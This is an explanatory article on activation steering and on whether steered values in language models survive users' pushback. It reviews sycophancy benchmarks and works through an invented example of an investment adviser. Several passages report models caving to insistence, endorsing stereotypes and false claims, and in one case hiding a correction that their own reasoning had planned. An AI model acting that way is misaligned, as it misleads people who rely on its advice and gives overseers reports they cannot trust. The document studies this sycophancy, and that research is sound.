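# How well steered values in language models hold up when users push back

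## What does it mean to steer a model's values, and for those values to give way?

Activation steering changes a large language model's behaviour by altering some of the numbers the model computes as it produces each word, without retraining it or giving it written instructions. Researchers have used the technique to make models more or less truthful, agreeable, risk-seeking or likely to refuse requests. In the standard experiment, they examine a single reply. Real conversations go on longer, and the user may object, repeat the objection or lose patience. Few experiments have directly tested whether values set by steering hold up when users do this.

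### How steering works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token in the prompt into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. Each layer of the model adds the result of its calculation to this vector, and the model decodes the final vector into a prediction of the next token (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023). It then appends a token and runs again. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call its content at one layer and one token an activation.

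Layers also let each token draw on earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention. For every token, a layer computes a key, which is used to set how much later tokens draw on it, and a value, which is the content they receive. (This sense of "value" is unrelated to preferences.) The model stores these keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute the whole conversation for each new token.

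Steering in its simplest form is one addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation that the rest of the model receives. A positive α pushes the model toward the behaviour that v represents and a negative α pushes it away, as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) explains. If v has length one, the addition raises the activation's component along v by exactly α. At strength 5, a component of 3 becomes 8 and a component of −4 becomes 1. The starting value depends on everything in the conversation so far, including the user's latest message.

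The usual way to find v is by contrast. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions and ended each one twice, once with the letter of the answer that showed a behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that showed its opposite. They recorded the activation at that letter both times, subtracted, and averaged over all the pairs:

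v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

N is the number of pairs, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the two activations for pair i. Both activations in a pair come from the same question, so its topic cancels out and what remains should be the behaviour. But if the cautious answers in a dataset are also longer or more formal, the vector will also encode length and formality. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a flaw by drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics, and the score of an unfiltered steering vector fell by 46%.

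A value of α means little outside its own experiment. Panickssery and colleagues used multipliers around 1 or 2. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, scaled their vectors to length one and then multiplied them by numbers from −900 to 900, where negative numbers steer toward caution and positive ones toward risk-seeking. Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a fraction of each activation's length.

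In every case, steering can only be made so strong before the text degrades. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate a model's preference for a concept from what they call utility, its ability to produce coherent text that fits the task. As steering strength increases from zero, preference rises roughly in a straight line and then flattens, while utility is highest near zero and declines from there. They illustrate very strong steering with a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) likewise found that weak steering did little and strong steering produced incoherent replies. Even between these extremes, a vector does not always have the intended effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025)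 cites several findings that the effect varies greatly from one behaviour to another and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. In a mild example from the Llama 2 experiments, adding the sycophancy vector to the 13-billion-parameter model lowered its sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60.

Steering one token also affects the remaining layers and later tokens. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) warn that small changes can compound into one that is too large. A steered reply can affect the rest of a conversation through its words, which the user can read and dispute, and through the shifted keys and values in the cache, which later replies draw on for as long as the software keeps them. Researchers also differ over which tokens to steer. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector only after the user's prompt, while Zhu and colleagues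 added it at every position. When a user objects in a later turn, the first method steers only the model's answer, while the second also steers how the model processes the objection.

### Three places for a disposition

Besides activation steering, a developer who wants a cautious model can use a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions at the start of the conversation, or fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights (its trained parameters) through further training. All three methods can be used to give a model the same character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared them on personas ranging from sarcastic to loving to malevolent.

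| Where the disposition sits | What the developer changes | What an objection runs up against |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text in the conversation | A sentence, which later sentences can contradict or reinterpret |
| Activations | Numbers at each steered token | No sentence; a push that recurs while steering stays on |
| Weights | The model's parameters | No sentence; a changed response to every input, the objection included |

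A prompt and a user's message are both text that the model reads through the same attention mechanism, and the user can write that the prompt's instruction is out of date, does not apply, or is wrong. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) gives a simple example of conflicting instructions, in which the system prompt calls for fewer than five words and the user asks for more than thirty. A steering vector has no wording to quote or reinterpret, so the user can argue only with the model's replies.

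The difference between a vector and fine-tuning is easier to see in algebra. Xu and colleagues write a single layer's calculation under any of these interventions as

hᵢ₊₁ = (W + m₁ΔW)hᵢ + (b + m₂Δb)

where W and b are the layer's weights and its constant term, ΔW and Δb are the changes to them, and m₁ and m₂ set the size of those changes. Steering touches only b, so it adds the same amount whatever the input hᵢ happens to be. Fine-tuning can also change W, and the resulting shift, ΔW times hᵢ, depends on the input. In principle, then, training can teach a model to respond in one way to an ordinary question and in another to an angry objection. A constant vector cannot make that distinction by itself, though the layers above it may respond differently to the sum.

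Prompts can still counteract a steering vector. Panickssery and colleagues combined their vectors with system prompts instructing the model to behave in the opposite way. For corrigibility, a willingness to let developers correct or change the model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.57 with no intervention and 0.83 with the vector. Adding an opposing prompt to the vector lowered the score to 0.59, cancelling nearly the whole gain. The experiment tested opposing developer instructions on multiple-choice questions, not pushback from users.

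### What counts as a value

A "value" here is a consistent pattern in how a model chooses between options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to choose one outcome from each pair with a single letter. They call preferences coherent if they are complete (the model ranks any two outcomes or is indifferent between them) and transitive (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z). Coherent preferences can be represented by a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the model prefers x to y.

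Real answers are noisy, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models fitted this scheme better, and in the largest ones fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. On this picture, steering a model toward caution means lowering μ for risky options relative to safe ones, across many different choices.

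One objection to multiple-choice questionnaires is that stated preferences often diverge from behaviour, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) partly addresses this by examining choices among real tasks. It again found that coherence rises with capability, although it also cites work that found only moderate coherence. These studies test whether models have consistent preferences at all, without any pressure from a user.

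Values differ from style. When Maiya and colleagues asked their differently trained versions of one model where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and protective versions all refused, each in its own style. If a cautious adviser drops the sober tone but keeps the recommendation, only its style has changed.

Values also differ from factual answers, which hold up far better under pushback. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had scripted users push a position for three turns on eight models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. By the last turn, the models had adopted a wrong answer on well-established facts in 1.3% of conversations. On personal choices, where no correct answer exists and no trained rule forbids agreement, they had endorsed the user's position in 77.0%. These models were not steered. Advice about someone's savings is probably closer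 to a personal choice than to an established fact, so a model's firmness about facts is weak evidence that it will stay cautious when a user pushes back.

### A cautious adviser under pressure

Suppose a developer steers a model toward caution and offers it as an investment adviser, with no system prompt. Ana tells the model that her savings are $40,000 and asks whether to put all of it into one chipmaker's shares. The model advises against it and recommends a broad index fund, with some cash held back. Ana then sends five more messages.

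First she asks what an index fund costs to hold. This is a neutral follow-up, which lengthens the conversation without disputing anything. Then she writes, "Are you sure? That sounds timid." This is bare doubt, the mildest form of pushback. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) uses a similarly strict notion of pushback, instructing its simulated user to express disagreement, frustration or scepticism without adding information or changing the original request.

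In her third message, Ana gives reasons. She is thirty, she won't need the money for decades, and shares have tended to beat cash over long periods. Giving reasons makes language models more likely to yield. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) compared rebuttals that gave only a different answer with rebuttals that also gave some or all of the reasoning behind it. Every model yielded more often when the rebuttals gave more of the reasoning, even when that reasoning was flawed.

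In her fourth message she repeats that she wants to buy the chipmaker. In her fifth she says angrily that she is tired of lectures and that the adviser should just tell her to buy. Evidence from unsteered models is divided on whether emotional pressure works better than repetition. Yang and colleagues kept the user's demand word for word the same and varied only what came before it. Plain repetition led to 15.0% adoption, slightly more than fallacies or emotional appeals did. In *SPINE*, by Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), a second model played a stubborn user for up to 25 turns and chose its own tactics. Emotional appeals had the strongest association with a weakening position, which occurred in 44.3% of the turns that used them. The first design isolates the effect of the framing better, since the simulated user in the second may turn to emotion when the target is already wavering. But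 the emotional framings in the first were joy, despair and relief from anxiety, and did not include anger.

After the fifth message, the adviser's reply can take one of four forms.

- **Holding.** The model still advises against the purchase. It may apologise for its tone or explain itself differently.
- **Switching.** The model now recommends putting the $40,000 into the chipmaker.
- **Withdrawing.** The model replies that the decision is Ana's and that it has no view. It has dropped the recommendation without adopting hers.
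- **Becoming incoherent.** The model produces something like "caution caution diversify the the", or text that no longer bears on the question.

A model gives way if it switches to the user's position or withdraws its own. Withdrawal is easy to miss because it can look like politeness, and because a test that measures only agreement with the user will not detect it. Tang and colleagues separately record whether each reply still includes the correct position, since a model can drop it without asserting the user's claim.

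Incoherent replies need their own category because strong steering can garble a model's output. If an engineer doubles the steering strength, the adviser may never recommend the chipmaker again, but only because it no longer recommends anything. Counting garbled replies as firm ones would make the strongest and most damaging steering look the most robust.

### Drift and justified revision

A steered value can weaken without any pushback. Researchers call this drift, and it also affects dispositions set by prompts. Xenos and colleagues ran twenty-turn conversations with neutral follow-ups and counted the replies that were fluent and still expressed the intended concept. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%, though the concepts were topics more than values. In Ana's conversation, drift and pushback are hard to tell apart, because by her fifth message the adviser has faced both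 more turns and more pressure. We can measure the effect of pushback by comparing her conversation with one of equal length in which she asks only neutral questions.

A model can also stop following the steering when no user has objected. McKenzie and colleagues found this when they steered Llama-3.3-70B toward irrelevant topics. In 3.8% of replies, the model stopped, acknowledged a mistake and gave a better answer while the steering was still on.

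An adviser should revise its view when given good reasons, which makes it harder to say when a model has wrongly given way. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish two kinds of user message. A pressure message expresses disagreement but adds no information, and a model that abandons a correct answer after one shows what they call unsupported yielding. An evidence message adds relevant information, and a model that corrects a wrong answer after one shows rational updating. These definitions depend on knowing the right answer, which a question of values may not have. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a test better suited to values, which is to judge a revision by the support available at the time, regardless of the outcome. By that test, an adviser that gave in to shouting was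 wrong to do so even if the chipmaker's shares later triple.

A recommendation depends on beliefs as well as values, so it can change while the values stay the same. In the terms of Mazeika and colleagues, the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a cautious adviser's utility is the logarithm of the client's total wealth, so that every doubling counts the same. The chipmaker has an even chance of turning $40,000 into $88,000 or into $8,000, and the fund will reliably turn it into $42,000. If the $40,000 is all Ana has, the adviser values the gamble the same as a certain √(88,000 × 8,000), or about $26,500, which is far less than the fund's $42,000. Now Ana mentions that she has another $960,000 in safe bonds. The gamble would leave her with $1,048,000 or $968,000, which the adviser values the same as a certain $1,007,200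 or so, while the fund would leave her with $1,002,000. The adviser should now recommend the chipmaker, even though its utility function is the same.

Ana's third message falls in between. A horizon of several decades is a good reason to hold less cash and more shares, and a sound adviser would change their advice to that extent, but it is not a reason to hold shares in only one company.

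## How is giving way measured?

In a test of giving way, a user pushes back against a position the model has taken, and an evaluator judges whether each later reply still expresses that position. The experiments below all test user pushback on unsteered models, so their results serve as a baseline. If an unsteered model abandons half its positions within five turns, a steered model that does the same is not unusually prone to giving way.

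### Counting the turns before a flip

The most direct measure is how long a model keeps its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) measures this with SYCON Bench, a benchmark of 500 five-turn dialogues. In 100 of them, the researchers assign the model one side of a debate and instruct it to maintain that side, and the user then disagrees four times in the same words, without giving a reason. In another 200, the user asks for advice in a way that implicitly assumes a stereotype. In the last 200, the user's question contains a false belief. The user's later messages in these last two groups follow a script. In the stereotype dialogues, for instance, the user cites personal experience, then other people's experience, then a study or news article, and finally suggests that the trait is innate.

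GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grades whether each reply is in line with the expected position. Hong and colleagues then calculate two averages. They define the first, turn of flip, as the earliest turn at which a reply departs from the position, but their reported averages run from below 1 to almost 5, so in practice they count the replies that held before that point. The second, number of flips, counts every switch between holding the position and yielding. If a model holds in its first two replies, yields in the third, recovers in the fourth and yields again in the fifth, its turn of flip is 2 and its number of flips is 3. A model that yielded in the third reply and never recovered would have the same turn of flip but only one flip.

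In the debates, larger models were much firmer. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 held its position for 0.83 turns and flipped 2.63 times on average, while the 72-billion-parameter version held for 4.90 turns and flipped 0.02 times. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 17 models, at 4.97 turns. But these scores only measure how well models hold a position they were told to defend. The models did far worse on the stereotypes, where they had no such instruction. GPT-4o went from 4.67 turns in the debates to 1.23 on the stereotypes, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 4.90 to 1.32. Part of that gap comes from first replies that didn't challenge the stereotype, which score zero turns even though the user hasn't pushed back yet.

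### Simulated users who answer back

In SPINE, the 25-turn test by Tang and colleagues, a simulated user reads the model's last reply before writing each one-sentence challenge, so unlike a scripted user, it can exploit weak points in that reply. It chooses from 24 tactics, such as appeals to popularity or pity, and plain disagreement. A grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, scores every reply from 4 (firmly rejects the user's claim) down to 0 (asserts the claim as a general truth). A score of 0 counts as a collapse and ends the conversation. For each kind of question, the table gives the percentage of 100 conversations that had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

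| Model | False beliefs, turn 5 | False beliefs, turn 25 | Stereotypes, turn 5 | Stereotypes, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.6 Terra appears not to give way on stereotypes after five turns, but by turn 25 it has endorsed one in five. Claude Sonnet 5 graded its own replies, so its figures may be biased. These four models each had between 2 and 8 failures on false beliefs in their first answers, before any pushback. Olmo3-7b-Instruct, a small open model, had 37, so only 20 points of its 57% collapse rate at turn 5 came from yielding to pushback.

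Users who adapt put much more pressure on a model than fixed scripts do. Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same 100 false beliefs with both. With the fixed scripts from SYCON Bench, it gave way in 20% of conversations by turn 5. With an adaptive user, the rate rose to 33% when the user was limited to four tactics and 50% when the user had the full set. A fixed script may therefore be a fairly weak test of a steering method.

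The threshold for a collapse is also high. When a user insisted that people from one country are generally thieves, a model replied that the user need not believe it but "should act as if they are". The grader gave this reply a 1, so it did not count as a collapse. A withdrawal would not count either. Even a collapse does not show that the model has lost the correct answer. Tang and colleagues checked the step-by-step reasoning at the moment of collapse for models that reveal it. In 83% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapses on false beliefs, the reasoning still contained the correct answer. In one of them, the reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

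The best figures for the newest models come from *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026). A simulated user sends five messages, following a plan but adapting the wording to the model's replies. Across 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy, Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2%, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Failures include unearned praise and lopsided weighing of evidence. The failure closest to giving way is abandoning a supported position because the user insists, is upset or claims status. It occurred in 33% of scenarios on average across eight models, with a range from 14% to 46%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of every scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one.

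A system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first cut this kind of yielding from 33% to 5%. Any steering method meant to make current models firmer has to be judged against that result. But the prompt also made Gemini 3.8 Flash do worse in 110 other scenarios, which tested how models respond to users' feelings. Its failure rate there rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, typically because it ignored or misdescribed what the user had shared.

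### When a change of position is right

A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on SYCON Bench if its first answer was the expected one. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests persuasion in both directions. Its test, DuET-PD, begins with a multiple-choice question about general knowledge or safety. The user then spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model answered correctly, or for the right answer if it did not. After each turn, the researchers ask the original question again, but they leave this check out of the conversation so that the model's choice does not influence the next turn.

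GPT-4o abandoned 51.1% of its correct answers to knowledge questions and 12.5% of those to safety questions. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, abandoned 96.7% and 94.2%. But GPT-4o also rejected more valid corrections on safety questions, accepting 26.3% of them compared with 85.3% on knowledge questions.

The experiment's headline figure is GPT-4o's 27.3% accuracy on the knowledge questions after three turns of misleading persuasion. Tan and colleagues describe this as the share of cases in which the model kept its correct stance, but it had answered only 55.9% of the questions correctly to begin with, and it kept about 49% of those correct answers. Final accuracy is lowered both by correct answers the model abandoned and by questions it got wrong from the start. Comparing a strongly prompted model with a weakly steered one by counting cautious replies at turn 5 would create the same confusion.

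In the simplest form of pressure in DuET-PD, the user just repeats each turn that another answer is correct. The open models changed 76.0% of their correct answers under this repetition, slightly more than under evidence-based arguments (74.0%). GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed more under evidence-based arguments (40.9%) than under repetition (32.2%). Tan and colleagues call repetition their baseline, but because it is still pushback, it doesn't measure how many answers would have changed without any objection.

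DuET-PD also compares a prompt with fine-tuning on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the results on safety questions after three turns.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Correct answers abandoned | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| System prompt urging caution and critical thought | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Fine-tuned to resist misleading arguments | 0.7% | 1.2% |
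| Fine-tuned to resist those and accept corrections | 14.0% | 70.3% |

The model trained only to resist became almost impossible to persuade in either direction. Training on examples of both resisting and accepting persuasion worked much better, though less so on knowledge questions, where the model still abandoned 73.5% of its correct answers. The fine-tuned versions had an advantage over the prompt because they were trained on the same persuasion techniques used in the test.

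Where no answer key exists, researchers need another way to decide whether a change is justified. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* by controlling what the user says. In their benchmark, PERSIST, the user first establishes a lasting preference, then drops ambiguous or passing hints, and finally applies pressure through authority, urgency, emotion or similar means. Annotations written before the test specify whether the model should keep the earlier preference, ask a question, reply cautiously or adapt. Adapting counts as correct if the user has clearly and consistently changed their mind.

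PERSIST tests whether a model remembers and respects the user's preferences, so its scores are not evidence of the model's own values. On Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest earlier method preserved the established preference in 71.9% of the stressed cases. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 80.8% with a system that decides whether to accept, postpone or ignore each new piece of evidence. In a separate check, their system wrongly recorded unsupported changes 11.6% of the time when the preference came before the pressure and 20.9% when the pressure came first. A test of steered values could borrow this design by establishing Ana's finances first, then comparing the effect of a real change in them with the effect of mere insistence.

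Tests that count flips cannot distinguish giving way from changing position for a good reason. Pulipaka and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna in 55 scenarios where the user presents valid new evidence. SYCON Bench's grading counted a flip in 25 of them. The researchers' own grader, which reads the whole conversation, found nothing wrong in 14 of those 25. It also faulted nine conversations that contained no flip, because the model had accommodated the user in other ways.

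The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of test. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated a different sycophancy test, GPT-4o marked 93 of the 400 exchanges as sycophantic, while Gemini 3.8 Flash marked 40. A grader that only searches for expected words can miss flips. Human checks help, but they are also less certain when positions are implicit. In SYCON Bench, people agreed with GPT-4o on 98% of judgments in the debates and 81% of those about false beliefs.

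### What changes a flip rate

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses very short conversations and changes one element at a time, whereas long conversations vary many things at once. It covers about 760,000 replays with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contains a question, an answer the model has already given, one line of pushback and a request for a final answer. Most of the questions ask whether an action in a short story was morally wrong or acceptable.

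The matched control is the same replay with the pushback line deleted and every other character left in place. The effect of a line of pushback is then

Δ = (1/N) Σ (rᵢ − cᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, rᵢ is the share of replays of question i in which the model abandons its answer after the pushback, and cᵢ is the share in which it does so in the control. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 had judged it acceptable to pour water on an open wound to clean it. It gave the same verdict in the control. When the user added, "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong," it switched.

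Without a control that repeats the question with no pushback, ordinary inconsistency can be mistaken for giving way. On the longest of a set of arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when asked again with no pushback, while Claude Sonnet 5 changed about 1% or fewer. A raw flip rate would wrongly attribute Haiku's inconsistency to pushback from the user.

**Wording.** Huang and Zhang compared two kinds of pushback. In one, the user states the opposite opinion, with more or less confidence. In the other, the user disputes the answer without offering an alternative, for example by saying "I don't think your answer is right." On average, opposing opinions raised the flip rate by 12 to 13 percentage points and the firmer disputes by about 8. Insults and a bare "Are you sure?" raised it by less than 3. The effects differed widely between models. A fairly confident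 opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, while the mild dispute raised it by only 4.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13.1 points for the opinion and 21.7 for the dispute. Across ten models, the ranking by response to opinions had almost no relation to the ranking by response to disputes, with an average correlation of −0.01.

The effect of a user's stated confidence differed between models. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way more as the user's confidence rose, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave way most to a user who was only leaning the other way. Testing a steered model with a single sentence of pushback therefore doesn't show how it would respond to pushback worded differently.

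**Closeness to the boundary.** Some answers are near coin tosses. To find them, Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times and calculated

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of answers on one side. If all 21 answers agree, u is 0. If they split 17 to 4, u is about 0.38, and an even split would give 1. On questions with u of at least 0.35, a fairly confident opinion raised the flip rate by about 40 points more than on questions where the model had been unanimous. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten questions in this group, against 25.5 points over all questions. Unanimity did not make it immune, since it still moved by 17.5 points on those questions. They are so numerous that they contribute about half of the total effect in the models that opinions moved most.

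Steering can move a model to either side of such a boundary or leave it close by. Suppose that a vector raises the share of cautious answers from 40% to 60%, while a system prompt raises it to 95%. Both versions can open a conversation with the same cautious sentence, but the model steered with the vector is much closer to 50%. If it then gives way sooner, the cause may be weak steering rather than how activation steering works.

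Choosing only conversations that open cautiously does not solve the problem, because a weakly steered model could give a cautious first reply by chance and then return to its usual answer. Huang and Zhang also replayed answers that a model had given in only a minority of its attempts. In nine of ten models, the opposing opinion then increased flips by 33 to 77 points. The exact wording made little difference, because the models were mostly returning to their usual answer.

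**Answer format.** Many steering experiments score only a single letter or a yes or no. With yes/no questions, pushback made models more inclined to answer "no" to both "was it wrong?" and "was it acceptable?", although those answers give opposite verdicts. Restricted formats also reduced the effect of disputes more than the effect of opinions. Huang and Zhang therefore rely mainly on free replies that end with a stated verdict.

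Two Claude models with high flip rates behaved differently on the arithmetic problems, which have known answers. After most kinds of civil pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its calculation again in 70% to 91% of replies, up from 15% in the control, and when it did, it usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones.

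All of these results come from a single line of pushback, which can make a model look much firmer than it is. GPT-6 Astra flipped in 2 of 24,000 such replays of its first answers to the moral questions, but it failed more than a quarter of the time in the five-message scenarios of Pulipaka and colleagues. The two tests also differ in subject and in what they count as failure, so the gap doesn't measure how much persistence adds. It does show that passing the short test doesn't prove a model will stay firm in conversation.

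### A worked example

In an invented example, an engineer builds two cautious advisers from the same model, one with a steering vector and one with a system prompt, and runs 100 conversations with each. The steered adviser opens with cautious advice in 90 conversations and the prompted one in 95. The engineer continues each conversation that opened cautiously twice, once with four messages of pushback and once with four neutral questions, and looks at the reply in turn 5.

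| | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that start cautious | 90 | 95 |
| Still cautious after neutral questions | 72 (80%) | 76 (80%) |
| Still cautious after pushback | 54 (60%) | 38 (40%) |
| Lost to drift | 20 points | 20 points |
| Lost to pressure | 20 points | 40 points |

Under pressure, the steered adviser lost 40 points and the prompted one lost 60. Each lost 20 points even in the neutral conversations, so the engineer can attribute only the remaining 20 and 40 points to pressure.

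That 20-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38 points if we treat the four percentages as independent samples. Pairing the conversations could narrow the interval, but with fewer than 100 conversations per method, even a large advantage can be hard to distinguish from chance.

The result also depends on what the engineer counts as cautious. Suppose that 9 of the 54 steered replies that seemed to hold were garbled, and that none of the neutral ones were. Only 45 replies, or 50%, would then have held, and the drop under pressure would grow from 20 points to 30.

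### What a fair comparison requires

The steered, prompted and fine-tuned versions should express the value equally strongly before any pushback. An engineer can sample each version's first answer many times and adjust the steering strength, the prompt or the amount of training until the value appears about equally often on each question. The overall averages could match even if one version gave the same answer every time on most questions and split evenly on the rest, while another leaned mildly toward caution on all of them. The engineer should also report the conversations whose first answer was not in line with the value (10 steered and 5 prompted ones in the example).

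Each version of the test needs its own neutral control. In a one-line test, the control is the same prompt without the pushback. Over several turns, the model's replies soon diverge, so the two conversations can't match exactly. The closest control starts with the same question and first answer, replaces each objection with a neutral question of similar length, and keeps the steering on for the same tokens. If the steering differed between the conversations, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the user's objections.

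Each reply should get separate grades for the value and for coherence, from a grader that does not know which method produced it. The coherence grade is needed because a reply can be garbled, or can repeat an earlier one without engaging with the user. The untuned version of Olmo 3 often repeated itself this way in SPINE, where a repeated correct reply counted as holding the value.

The pushback should include stating an opposing opinion, disputing the answer without giving a reason, arguing with reasons, and persisting over several turns, with separate results for each. Fixed messages give every version the same words. An adaptive user applies more realistic pressure but may treat each version differently, so a thorough comparison would use both. Some conversations should also include a good reason to change the recommendation, such as the news that Ana has another $960,000 in safe bonds,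 to test whether the adviser responds to relevant facts differently from how it responds to her anger.

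## Why would a steered value give way to argument?

A steered value gives way when the pressure from the conversation outweighs the push from the steering. To compare the two, we can measure the model's leaning in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that its next reply expresses the value. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 2.5 means 92% and −2.5 means 8%. Probabilities can't simply add up, because they stop at 100%, but separate influences on a choice can add up in log-odds. That gives a simple account:

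Lₜ = b + s − Pₜ

Here b is the model's bias before steering, s is what steering adds, and Pₜ is the pressure built up after t messages of pushback. When Lₜ is below zero, the model is more likely to abandon the value than to express it.

The table shows an invented version of Ana's adviser and two variations. The adviser's bias is −0.5, so without steering it would give cautious advice 38% of the time. Steering adds 3, which raises the log-odds to 2.5, and each of Ana's objections subtracts 0.8. In the first variation, each objection counts half as much as the one before. In the second, a system prompt replaces the steering vector. The prompt also adds 3 at first, but it loses 20% of its remaining influence every turn, perhaps because it makes up a shrinking share of the conversation.

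| Objections so far | Steering, steady pressure | Steering, halving pressure | Fading prompt, steady pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 (92%) | 2.5 (92%) | 2.5 (92%) |
| 1 | 1.7 (85%) | 1.7 (85%) | 1.1 (75%) |
| 2 | 0.9 (71%) | 1.3 (79%) | −0.2 (46%) |
| 3 | 0.1 (52%) | 1.1 (75%) | −1.4 (20%) |
| 4 | −0.7 (33%) | 1.0 (73%) | −2.5 (8%) |

If every objection counts equally, the steered adviser gives way at the fourth objection and the prompted adviser at the second. If each objection counts half as much as the last, the total pressure stays below 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + … = 1.6, so the steered adviser's log-odds never fall below 0.9 and it holds. The prompted adviser would still give way at the third objection, because the prompt's influence keeps shrinking.

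The same objection has a larger effect when the model is close to an even split. The first objection lowers the chance of a cautious reply from 92% to 85%, and the fourth lowers it from 52% to 33%. An adviser can therefore look steady for two or three turns and then change quickly. Even the adviser whose log-odds of a cautious reply never fall below 0.9 would leave out the caution in up to 29% of its replies, so a test that stops at the first lapse would record some flips for it.

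### Do steering and context add up?

Steering can be treated as a fixed addition to the log-odds if they depend on a weighted sum of the activation, w·h, where w is the direction that represents the preference. Adding m times the steering vector v, where m is the steering strength (α in earlier formulas), changes this sum to w·h + m(w·v). The conversation affects only the first term and steering only the second, so steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the user has written. This would no longer hold if steered text in the key-value cache strengthened the effect over time, or if the software adjusted the steering to the model's state.

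Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether steering and context add up in this way, using examples in place of objections. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question, they placed up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as a particular persona would. There were five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. They also steered the model toward or away from the persona at 33 different strengths. Their equation for a persona-matching answer is

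log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−δ)

where N is the number of examples, b is the model's bias, a is how strongly the vector acts, and γ is how much the examples count. The exponent contains δ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each further example count for less than the last. (Bigelow and colleagues call it α.)

They fitted the four constants and then predicted the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Predictions and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

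N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−δ))

The predicted and actual crossing points had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B, two other models of similar size. When the vector pushed away from the persona, the model needed more examples before adopting it. This is the closest the experiment comes to pushback, because the steering and the conversation work against each other.

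The examples were all consistent with one another and showed the assistant behaving in a certain way, so they differ from an objection like Ana's, which disputes what her adviser has said. The equation also describes averages over many conversations rather than a single one, and the method failed on at least one model, phi-4-mini, where steering had no clear effect.

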